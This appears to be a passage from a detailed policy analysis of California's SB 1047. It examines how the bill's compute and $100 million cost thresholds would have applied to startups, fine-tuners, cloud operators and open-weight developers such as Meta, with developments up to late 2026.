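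That list includes "Loveable Labs Incorporated". Apart from an extra letter, the name matches the legal name in Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), so it was almost certainly the Swedish company now known for software that builds applications from written instructions. According to the encyclopedia article *Lovable (company)*, Lovable began in Stockholm in 2023 and grew out of a tool that used large language models to write code. It resembled the startups in dispute more closely than Notion did, because it was about a year old and building on language models.

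The opponents' lists were much longer. More than 140 founders signed Y Combinator's letter, and the National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms of every kind, also opposed the bill. Wiener's office replied that tech workers supported it even more strongly than the general public, but the release did not name the polls, and tech workers' support doesn't show what founders thought. None of these lists is a survey, since Y Combinator had asked its own companies to write in and the sponsors were equally free to recruit supporters.

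A better guide is what each company could know. Notion could see from the bill's text that it put no duties on a company that only used someone else's model, whatever the company's size. Its confidence about indirect effects is harder to apply to other companies. In the same *Los Angeles Times* feature, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association took the opposite side from Last and predicted that developers would withhold useful models from Californians. A company of Notion's size could probably negotiate with another supplier or absorb a price increase, but Tulip Trials, the healthcare company that depended on open models, had less room to adjust.

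## Which startups would have been large enough to be covered

Wiener said that SB 1047 applied to "only large labs, not startups". a16z replied that the $100 million threshold would not exempt startups, because even early-stage ones spent more than that on training. Both claims depend on what the threshold measured, and both can be checked against figures up to late 2026.

### What the $100 million measured

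The $100 million threshold applied only to the cost of the computing power used to train a single model. It excluded salaries, data, and the computing a company uses to answer its customers' requests. On the most natural reading, it also excluded experiments that never became part of the finished model.

These omissions make a big difference. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing several leading models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The rest went on hardware and energy, partly for experiments before the final run. At those rates, a company that spent $100 million developing a model would have spent between $51 million and $71 million on computing, and less than that on the final run. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI spreads the price of chips over time, whereas the bill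 used rental prices, which include the cloud company's profit.

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but as of mid-2024 no known model from any company had reached 10^26 operations. The money has to pay for training several models, running them, and a lot of trial and error. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that labs need these experiments to be sure of their methods before committing to a long and expensive training run.

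a16z's evidence, the sums that startups had raised for training, was about money of this broader kind, and the firm also counted data as a training cost. By the bill's measure, its claim that early-stage startups "routinely exceed" $100 million is very hard to believe. Foley & Lardner had estimated that $100 million would pay for about 10^26 operations in 2024, twice the compute of the largest model then known. If early-stage startups had routinely spent that much on single runs, they would have been training larger models than Google. The footnotes to a16z's letter name the three models that had probably passed even 3 × 10^25 operations: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4. They came from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

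### How many operations $100 million buys

The cost of 10^26 operations depends on the chip, how efficiently the developer uses it and the rental price. In 2024 the usual chip for large training runs was Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Chips spend some time waiting for data, so suppose a developer gets 40 percent of that maximum. One H100 then does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly 32,000 chips running for three months.

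The run costs $140 million at $2 per chip-hour but $70 million at $1, which is below the bill's $100 million threshold even though the model is the same. Because a model had to exceed both thresholds, the compute needed for coverage was the larger of 10^26 operations and the amount that $100 million would buy.

| Price of one H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Compute above which a model is covered |
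|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $210 million | 4.7 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $140 million | 7 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $1.40 | about $100 million | about 10^26 | about 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.8 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 |

Estimates made in 2024 for the cost of 10^26 operations fell on both sides of the bill's $100 million threshold. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had put it at $70 million, or $110 million on the older A100 chip. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cited those figures in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, after the June amendment, and expected the cost to drop below $100 million within the year.

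The number format used in training could also have affected whether the bill covered a developer. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, and the bill counted all "integer or floating-point operations" alike. At $2 per H100-hour, a developer that could train entirely in 8-bit numbers might have reached 10^26 operations for around $70 million and stayed outside the bill.

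### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Engine argued that the thresholds would not protect startups for long because computing would get cheaper. This would have been a good objection to a threshold based only on the number of computing operations, since a training run that cost $140 million one year might cost $35 million a few years later, when many more companies could afford it.

Because of the $100 million floor, falling compute prices alone would never have made a startup with a smaller training budget a developer under the bill. A startup that can spend $40 million on a training run can buy about 2.8 × 10^25 operations at $2 per GPU-hour, and 1.1 × 10^26 at 50 cents. The second figure is above the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, but the startup would still have no duties because it spent only $40 million.

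Mowshowitz, who favored the bill, disliked this for the opposite reason. He wrote that the earlier version would have grown stronger over time, while the new one would grow weaker because increasingly powerful models would cost less than $100 million. In his view, the dollar figure had in effect replaced the operation count.

a16z made a version of Engine's argument too. It predicted that the number of models the law covered would at least triple within a year, and called it a "virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups, citing Moore's law, the tendency of chips to improve at little extra cost. It compared the bill to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" by their speed and would now apply to a smartphone. But the comparison leaves out the bill's price test. A law that restricted only computers above a certain speed that also cost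 more than $10 million would not apply to a phone.

Growing training budgets are a more serious concern for startups. According to Epoch AI, the cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At $2 per GPU-hour, a startup spends about $1.4 million to train a model with 10^24 operations. If its spending grew at the same rate, it would take almost five years to reach $100 million, compared with about three at a16z's growth rate for compute, and it would need investors to fund each increase.

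Some companies will grow large enough to be covered. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, shows that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. The bill's yearly inflation adjustment would have done little for a company trying to keep up with the most expensive models. At 3 percent inflation, the $100 million threshold would have risen to only about $116 million in five years.

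The startups that could have become covered were therefore those that raised much more money to train much larger models. Engine's broader worry was that the bill might discourage founders from doing so. That worry does not depend on falling prices, so this objection does not apply to it.

### How far officials could have lowered the threshold

From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have changed the operation counts but not the dollar figures. Under the enrolled bill, it would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as dangerous, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of industry, academics and the open-source community. If the agency had failed to act, the old counts would have stayed in force.

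Lowering the bill's computing threshold would have had a limited effect, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train to be covered. At $2 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the threshold below that would have covered no additional models. At $1 per GPU-hour, lowering it at all would have had no effect. Engine had also worried that officials might raise the threshold as technology improved, but that would have exempted more models.

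A more recent proposal shows why the floor mattered. In June 2026 Anthropic began recommending that rules for large developers apply from 10^25 operations, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). By the arithmetic above, a run of that size costs about $14 million at $2 an hour, less than half of the $38 million that the average AI startup in NVCA's figures had raised.

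According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a bill Anthropic had drafted around a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover much smaller startups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that in late November he put leading models at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times that threshold. Even if he is right about the newer bill, SB 1047 could not have covered a $14 million training run unless the Legislature passed a new law.

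### Young companies above and below the line

At least one young company trained a model large enough to be covered. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in February 2025 it released Grok 3, the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated training compute above 10^26 operations. At $2 per H100-hour, any training run of that size would also have cost more than the bill's $100 million threshold.

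Its next model, Grok 4, would almost certainly have been covered. Epoch AI puts its training compute at about 5 × 10^26 operations. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI calculated that the training run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or about $2 an hour. According to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025), xAI used as much compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, as on the earlier stage of training. Either stage alone would have been enough to make Grok 4 a covered model.

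xAI released Grok 4 less than two years after it was founded, according to TBPN Digest. If a startup means a young company, Wiener's "not startups" was wrong within a year of the veto. But xAI was not the small team that a16z and NVCA had described, and Wiener's other description, "large labs", fits it well. Epoch AI estimates that by June 2025 xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis contained more than $7 billion of computing hardware. 钛媒体's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese survey of the leading American AI companies, reports that xAI has since merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

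DeepSeek-V3, the model that made DeepSeek famous, was far below the bill's thresholds. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that also dates from 2023. Visual Capitalist's *Charted* gives the model's reported training cost as $6 million and notes that people dispute the figure. At $2 an hour, that would buy about 3 million H100-hours, or roughly 4 × 10^24 operations at 40 percent efficiency. The actual cost would have to be about 17 times the reported figure to meet the cost threshold, and the model would still need to meet the threshold for operations.

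Mistral, Reflection AI and Arcee also train their own models and are the kind of company people on both sides had in mind. Their fundraising alone cannot show whether any of them has passed the bill's tests, for the same reason a16z's figures could not. The number of chips a company uses is a better guide. A startup would need about four years to complete 10^26 operations with 2,000 H100s, and almost ten months with 10,000. Even ten months is a long time to spend on one model while competitors release several.

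Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training, so no startup in its data had crossed that threshold earlier. The data includes only publicly announced, notable models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, so it could be missing a secret or poorly documented training run.

Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures count models rather than companies, and one company can release several in a year. They also leave out SB 1047's cost threshold, which would have excluded more of these models as computing got cheaper. The projection assumes that developers will keep using more compute to make better models, but one of the largest companies now says it has often not needed to.

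### Large companies' models below the line

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that outsiders' estimates had usually been too high, and attributed much of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute.

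Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the figures included reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026). This matters because SB 1047 counted the compute used in every stage of training. The post also quotes Kaplan's remark that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

Under the bill's original thresholds, none of those models would have been a covered model, whatever it cost to train. Anthropic might still have had duties under the bill, because "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov guessed in a reply to the LessWrong post that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more compute. But for much of its model range, one of the best-funded AI companies in the world would have had no more duties under SB 1047 than a startup.

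Supporters had presented the threshold as a way to identify the largest labs' most powerful models, but by 2026 it would have missed some of them. The agency could not have fixed this alone. Even if it had lowered the operation count in 2027, the $100 million floor would still have excluded any model that used considerably less than 10^26 operations, unless computing had become more expensive. McCandlish similarly criticized rules that rely only on 10^26 operations, and said that one such threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside regulators' reach, 凤凰网 reported.

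A startup able to match Anthropic's methods could also have built a highly capable model without becoming a developer under the bill, which is a problem for the opponents' argument. The threshold was less of a barrier to building frontier models than either side assumed in 2024, when people expected each generation of models to need several times more compute than the last.

Few startups could match those methods, though. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about 1.4 percent of that. Most of the money went to other things, including serving customers and running experiments to improve the company's algorithms. A startup might be able to afford such a run but lack the research needed to make it worthwhile.

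### Companies that rent out computing power

A young company could also have had duties under SB 1047 without training any model. The rules for computing clusters would have applied to any company that operated one, including newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Crusoe, which rent AI chips to other businesses.

The size requirement excluded almost all startups. Reaching the minimum of 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision or about 50,000 at 8-bit, and the bill did not specify which precision to use. At tens of thousands of dollars per chip, even 50,000 would cost more than $1 billion.

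Unlike the definition of a covered model, the cluster definition had no price test, and the bill did not let the agency update it. Only the Legislature could have raised the threshold. Engine was right about falling costs here, because a smaller company could have built a cluster that met the definition as chips got faster and cheaper.

The $100 million floor would still have given operators some protection, because their main duties began only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. A cloud company would normally know who was paying it that much. Assessing what the customer meant to train and logging the internet addresses it used to manage its machines would have been less routine. If a customer repeatedly used that much computing power, the operator would have had to confirm the customer's details and repeat the assessment each time.

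The bill set no period over which to add up a customer's computing use, and it counted all use, whether or not the customer was training a model. A business that rented 10,000 H100s for ten months to run a popular chatbot would have used enough computing power to train a covered model, so the cloud company would have had to investigate the business.

An operator that broke these rules would have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders. These penalties would have been small for a company with at least $1 billion of chips, and the operator would not have had to test its customers' models or take responsibility for what those models did.

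## What the bill asked of startups that use, adapt or supply large models

Most AI startups will never pay for a $100 million training run. They send requests to a larger company's model, fine-tune an open one or sell services to the labs. SB 1047 would have put almost no duties on these companies, but a16z claimed the opposite in its 2 August letter to Wiener. It wrote that the law would apply to people who changed a covered model "in any way", and it expected this to affect startups that rely on open models in particular.

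### Why modifying a model brought no duties

The firm based its claim on the bill's very broad definition of a covered model derivative. A copy of a covered model became a derivative if someone gave it access to tools or data, removed its safeguards or built it into other software. A startup that connected a covered model to its customers' files would have created a derivative, no matter how little it spent.

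But creating a derivative did not make anyone a developer. Every unlawful act listed in the July text of the bill, which a16z's letter addressed, was a failure by a developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. A startup that had only connected a model to its files was not a developer or an operator.

The bill defined "derivative" broadly because of a loophole that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found in June. At the time, the bill exempted derivatives from most requirements, so a developer could have trained a model, copied it to other hardware and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee made developers responsible for derivatives as well as for the original models. The broad definition therefore made the original developer responsible for more models, without imposing duties on the people who modified its model.

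The same amendments may have caused some of the alarm. Earlier in June the bill had stated that "an application developer using sourced models" was not a developer. The committee deleted the list of exclusions because it thought a lab might use one of them, the exclusion for computing clusters, to escape the bill. The new definition still did not cover companies that only built applications, but it no longer said so explicitly. A founder comparing the two versions could easily have thought that an exemption had been removed.

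a16z had a better argument about fine-tuning, which it said the bill covered "regardless of training costs". The July test did ignore what the fine-tuner spent. The $10 million floor first appeared in the text of 19 August, according to the dates in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, 17 days after the letter. It was one of a group of amendments that largely followed suggestions from Anthropic.

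### Three startups under the final bill

A startup that sends its users' questions to a lab's model over the internet has no copy of the weights and does no training. The enrolled bill would not have required it to write a protocol or pay for an audit, however many customers it had.

A startup that used a lab's model might have been affected by the bill through its contract with the lab. The enrolled bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions could be traced to that model, so a lab might have asked its customers to keep logs. The lab's safety protocol would also have had to state that anyone providing outside access to the model must follow the protocol. The lab would have decided how much of this work to pass on to its customers.

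The second startup spends $200,000 fine-tuning an open covered model, and the third spends $15 million. The table assumes, as before, that an H100 chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour in training. It shows the $15 million project at two computing prices and adds a $9 million project to show the effect of very cheap computing.

| Cost of fine-tuning | Price of one H100-hour | Operations | Is the startup a developer? |
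|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $2.00 | 1.4 × 10^23 | No, it is below both thresholds |
| $15 million | $2.00 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No, it uses too few operations |
| $15 million | $0.50 | 4.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| $9 million | $0.40 | 3.2 × 10^25 | No, it spends too little |

The startup spending $200,000 is far below both thresholds. The July text would also have excluded it, unless officials had later lowered the operations threshold about two-hundredfold. Under the enrolled bill, even that change would not have covered the startup, because its spending was a fiftieth of the $10 million floor.

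The $15 million startup would have become a developer under the bill only if it paid about 72 cents or less per H100-hour, or got an equally good price on other chips. At $2 an hour, it could have spent the same amount and had no duties under the bill. At 50 cents, the Assembly committee's phrase would have applied: responsibility for the fine-tuned model "switches over" to the startup. Before fine-tuning began, the startup would have needed a safety and security protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down. Tests, audits and reports would have been required later.

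The smallest company with the full set of duties would therefore have been one that spent just over $10 million on fine-tuning. Wiener usually described the bill as a law for models that cost more than $100 million to train, which leaves out this company. If compliance cost $2 million a year, as in the earlier illustration, that would be about 13 percent of a $15 million project and 2 percent of a $100 million training run.

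The bill was also unclear about the penalties this company would have faced. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power "used to train the covered model". That maximum was $1.5 million if only the startup's fine-tuning counted, but above $11.5 million if the original training run, which must have cost more than $100 million, also counted.

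Two startups could not safely have avoided the threshold by splitting the work, because the bill defined a "person" to include a group of people acting together. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* predicts that courts would have rejected such an arrangement. It also predicts that companies would rarely have reached the fine-tuning thresholds, which is plausible. In 2024 there was no covered model to fine-tune, and it would be unusual for a small company to spend more than $10 million on computing to adapt someone else's model.

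### Fine-tuned copies that the definition missed

The bill was apparently meant to make the original developer responsible for every fine-tuned copy that did not become a new covered model, and Mowshowitz describes the rule that way. But section 22602(f)(3), read literally, covered only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

Of the four projects in the table, only the $15 million one at $2 an hour fits. On this reading, the original developer would have been responsible for a copy altered for $15 million, but not for the far more common kind altered for $200,000.

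Deleting the dollar amount would have fixed the $200,000 case but not the $9 million one. The $9 million copy used too many operations in fine-tuning to be a derivative, and cost too little to be a new covered model. Such cases could arise once an hour on an H100 chip, or the same amount of computing on a newer chip, cost less than about 48 cents. A simpler rule would have covered both copies by treating any fine-tuned copy as a derivative unless it was a new covered model.

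A court might well have closed the gap, since judges try to avoid readings that make a law absurd. It could also have relied on another part of the definition, which included any copy "combined with other software". Few startups sell a model without other software, so this might have brought most commercial products back under the definition.

Even on the literal reading, a lab could not have ignored cheap fine-tuning. It would have had to explain in its protocol how its tests accounted for later modifications to the model, and the bill's definition of a modification included all fine-tuning, whatever it cost. The gap would have mattered mainly to labs deciding whether to publish their weights.

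Even the law firm Covington got this definition wrong. Its blog, Inside Global Tech, said that fine-tuned derivatives needed "at least" 3 × 10^25 operations, when the bill set that figure as a maximum. A startup relying on the blog might have thought that a very large fine-tuning run would produce only a derivative. But if that run cost more than $10 million, the startup would have become a developer.

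### Startups that work for the labs

Startups that sell services to large labs, such as preparing training data or testing models for dangerous behavior, would have been contractors or subcontractors under the bill. Its whistleblower rules would have applied to them even if they never handled a model's weights.

These whistleblower rules protected employees who told the state about the lab's violations or reported that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even one too small to count as a covered model. An engineer at a testing company could therefore have reported a small model that the company had built for itself. The bill also prohibited contractors from making false or misleading statements about their safety protocols in ways that already broke state law, but this would have mattered little to a company that didn't need a protocol.

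The July text required much more of contractors. Each had to notify its staff of their rights and run an internal channel for anonymous complaints. It also had to send each complainant a monthly update, share the complaints with its directors every quarter and keep the records for seven years. For a company of five people, this would have been a real administrative burden, and complaints would have been hard to keep anonymous.

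The August amendments left the complaints channel to the lab, which had to open it to its contractors' employees. The contractor's remaining duty was mostly not to silence or punish whistleblowers. California's Labor Code already protected whistleblowers, and violations of the bill that also broke the code carried the code's existing penalty.

Ordinary customers of a lab would not have had even this obligation, because buying access to a model does not make a company the lab's contractor. A startup could be both a customer and a contractor if it tested models for a lab and also built its own product on one of them.

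### Losing a model through a court order

a16z had warned that a lab's customers could lose a model through a court-ordered shutdown, and the July text named this remedy explicitly. A court could order a developer to shut down or delete a covered model, but only if the model had caused injury, property damage or theft, or was an imminent risk to public safety. The enrolled bill replaced these provisions with the general phrase "injunctive or declaratory relief", meaning court orders and rulings on what the law requires. It no longer mentioned deletion, but it also dropped the condition that harm or imminent danger come first.

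In principle, the final bill let the state ask for a court order earlier than the version a16z criticized did. But a court would not necessarily have shut down a model over late paperwork. Mowshowitz expected a court to tell a lab to fix the violation or stop what it was doing, and thought even that order would be difficult to obtain before any harm had occurred.

Customers might also have lost access to a model without a court order, if the lab had withdrawn it because the bill forbade labs to offer models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

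The danger of a full shutdown to a startup depended largely on where its model ran. A company that used a lab's model over the internet would have lost access to it. So would a company that had fine-tuned a model through the lab's own service, because the lab would still have controlled that copy. The second company would have been worse off because it could not simply have moved its fine-tuned version to another supplier.

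A startup running an open model on its own servers faced much less risk from a full shutdown, because a shutdown did not extend to copies outside the developer's control. The July text omitted the words "controlled by a developer" from the clause on covered models themselves, which gave a16z some reason to say that the shutdown requirement applied no matter who controlled the model. The August amendments added those words, which settled the point.

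Before shutting down a model, a lab had to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure, but not how it would affect its customers' businesses. Its published protocol did have to describe the conditions for a shutdown, unless the lab could justify redacting them. A careful startup could have read these conditions and arranged a second supplier.

A startup that rents access to a model already runs the risk that the supplier will stop offering it. The bill would have increased that risk, but a16z did not try to estimate by how much, which depends on how often labs would have broken the rules seriously enough for a court to intervene.

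### Liability that labs could not pass on

A lab with new legal risks has a reason to push them onto its customers. Section 22606(c) of the bill would have banned contract terms that did this, even in standard contracts that customers must accept as written.

Suppose a lab had to pay a $10 million penalty after someone misused its model through a startup's app. Under SB 1047, the lab could not have enforced a clause in its terms of service that made the startup repay the penalty. It could still have required the startup to follow safety rules and closed its account for breaking them, because those terms would not have shifted the lab's liability to anyone else.

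The bill's ban on shifting liability may have protected suppliers less well than customers. The ban concerned people who received access to a lab's products, whereas a testing company is paid to work for the lab. A lab might therefore have argued that it could still make the testing company cover the lab's losses if the tests missed something.

Startups were also responsible for their own carelessness under ordinary negligence law, with or without SB 1047. If the company with the $200,000 budget had stripped the safeguards from an open model and sold the result, people injured by it could have sued that company, even if the attorney general had also sued the original developer.

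a16z argued that existing law already limited this kind of liability. Software usually comes with a contract, and California courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses when a contract governs the relationship. This is a reasonable point about a business that loses sales because an app fails. It is much less relevant to the disasters SB 1047 was about, because a bystander injured in a chemical attack has no contract with the company that made the model, and the injury is not just financial.

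But the bill might have changed the evidence in such a lawsuit. A lab's published protocol would have explained how the lab tested for dangerous modifications. A startup that ignored the protocol's warning about removing a particular safeguard would have found it harder to convince a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

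## Whether large developers would have stopped releasing open models

The $100 million threshold could not guarantee startups a supply of open models. If large developers had kept their next models private to avoid responsibility for other people's copies, even startups with no duties under SB 1047 would have lost a source of models they relied on.

### Why startups depend on a few companies

When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it was the most powerful open model by a wide margin. Meta said training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. At $2 per H100-hour, that much computing would cost about $54 million. A startup could download the model for free and spend $200,000 adapting it, less than half a percent of that amount.

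Few companies can afford to train such a model, and most of those would rather sell access to it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained in an essay published with Llama 3.1 why Meta released its models instead. Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data center designs, because suppliers standardized on them, and it had benefited from outsiders' work on its free programming tools. He expected open models to benefit Meta in similar ways. Those benefits are indirect, though, so a small legal risk could be enough to make a company stop releasing its models.

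The legal risk came from fine-tuning. Meta trains its Llama models to refuse requests for help with bombs or cyberattacks, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the models to stop refusing. Lee argued that Meta probably couldn't prevent this, so the only way to comply with the July version of the bill might be to keep the weights private.

If large developers had stopped releasing open models, startups would have had to rent closed models from companies such as OpenAI. Each of those companies sets the price of its own model, whereas hosting companies compete to serve the same open model. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, told a Y Combinator audience in July 2024 that open models let "more small players" bring their ideas to market.

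### The objections from Meta and the open-model organizations

In a five-page letter to Wiener in June 2024, Meta vice president Rob Sherman wrote that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required safety tests for which no benchmarks existed. He also wrote that it discouraged "a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Wiener answered the same day: "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." Both of Wiener's statements were fair at the time, but Meta was arguing that releasing open models could become too risky even without a ban, which could hurt startups the bill didn't cover.

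The news site GovTech reported that Meta also complained of "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who might have to answer for how other people used their technology. Calvin, speaking for the bill's sponsors, replied that a company imposing such a severe risk on the public "without good justification" should take responsibility for the consequences.

Meta had an obvious interest in avoiding regulation, but some organizations with less at stake in any one model had similar worries. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener on 8 August together with EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They supported the bill's goals and praised CalCompute, but warned that the bill would "directly harm" researchers and small businesses that depended on open models (Mozilla et al., 2024).

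The three organizations mainly objected that developers would have to vouch for things they couldn't control. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model and its derivatives posed no unreasonable risk, and defined the phrase mostly by saying that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The organizations asked how anyone could name tests that would give that assurance about versions other people had yet to make. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a word processor gives a kidnapper almost no help, while the bill was about models that might help an attacker a great deal.

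They also wanted the state to consult the open-source community when it reset the compute threshold, and to recognize that many developers attach legal conditions to the weights they publish.

The August amendments, which began to appear 11 days later, met some of these requests. But on 30 August, after the bill had passed, Mozilla (2024) still asked Newsom to consider the "serious harms" the bill might do to open source. This is not surprising, since the joint letter had called for changes to the bill's "fundamental structure", and the amended bill still held the original developer responsible for other people's copies.

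Lee thought the outcome depended on the cost of future models. If companies could keep making frontier models for less than $100 million, the bill would not apply and would not threaten open models. If costs rose far enough, even Meta might stop giving its models away, whatever California did. The bill would matter if a model cost more than $100 million but Meta could still afford to release it openly. Lee thought there was a good chance of this, and that SB 1047 could then split the market into powerful closed models and "much weaker" open ones.

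### How much risk remained for a company like Meta

Some of the fears had good answers by the end of August. The shutdown duty clearly did not apply to copies outside Meta's control, and Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B with less than half the compute needed for the bill to cover it. Startups could have kept their copies, and Meta could have published more models of that size without any duties under the bill.

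For larger models, the change to reasonable care meant that a developer that tested a model competently but still misjudged it might have a defense. The definition of critical harm also protected Meta because it excluded harm from information reasonably available elsewhere, such as instructions for making a poison in a library book. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially added to the software's ability to cause that harm.

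The exclusion for public information applied only if the information was available from a source other than a covered model or a derivative of one. Meta therefore could not have relied on it by showing that a rival's covered model gave the same instructions, although it could still have argued that its own release had made no real difference to the attack.

The main problem for Meta was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That risk included harm from derivatives of the model, even ones the developer didn't control. Since fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's refusals, Meta would have had to judge the model by what it could do with its refusals removed. If it still couldn't seriously help an attacker, Meta could have released the model after testing it and recording the results. If it could then materially help someone build a biological weapon,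 the bill would probably have prevented the release. Supporters wanted that result. Mowshowitz told Lee that if the bill stopped such releases, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped."

Harder cases lay in between. Lee gave the example of a model that helps criminals attack computer systems but helps many more people defend them. He compared it to a truck, which nobody would ban just because someone could turn it into a bomb. Lee was unsure whether Meta could defend itself by citing a model's benefits. The final text probably improved Meta's chances, because courts applying a standard of reasonable care often weigh the burden of a precaution, including the benefits lost, against the risk it would remove. Calvin's phrase "without good justification" also suggests that benefits would count, though an email from a sponsor does not bind a court.

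Other parts of the same standard would have worked against Meta. A court could have compared its safety protocol with those of companies making similarly powerful models, most of which were closed. A company with a closed model can monitor for misuse, cut off customers and fix faults after release. Meta could not have done any of this for weights people had already downloaded, so a court might have decided that it should have taken more care before release.

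Bloomberg Law reported that Wiener had promised to free open-source developers from liability for models that others had substantially fine-tuned. The threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations fulfilled that promise but did little to address the problem Meta had raised. Fine-tuning on that scale costs about $43 million at $2 per H100-hour, and removing a model's refusals costs far less. The drafting error in the definition of derivatives might have exempted Meta from liability for cheaply altered copies, but a cautious lawyer would not have advised Meta to rely on it.

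A very large award against a developer would have been likely only after a disaster. For a model with $150 million of training compute, the largest penalty would have been $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages, and a cyberattack that qualified as a critical harm could by itself have done $500 million of damage. Mowshowitz read the bill as allowing fines only when a developer's carelessness had caused or materially enabled a critical harm, but under the text lesser harms could also lead to penalties.

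Meta would therefore have had little reason to stop publishing models below the threshold but a real reason to hesitate above it, especially as models became more useful to attackers. It could probably have kept a covered model private and published a distilled version, a small model trained to imitate the large one, with few legal worries. The bill defined derivatives as copies of a covered model, and a small model with newly trained weights is not a copy. Startups would then still have had a free model, though a weaker one than Meta's best.

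### Meta's retreat and return

Meta pulled back from open models even though Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In July 2025, a year after the Llama 3.1 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its first model that reasons through a problem step by step, and kept the weights private. It used the model mainly in its own products and gave outside access only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) noted that this made Muse Spark more closed than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

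On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model distilled from Muse Spark. It has 30 billion parameters, small enough to run locally, and its Apache 2.0 license allows commercial use (Hugging Face, 2026). Zuckerberg published an essay the same day arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. According to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026), Meta may also have wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

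Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Several hosting companies offered it from the first day. The license has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, so it is less open than Glimmer's. Startups that don't qualify for free use will need Meta's agreement, as they would with a closed model.

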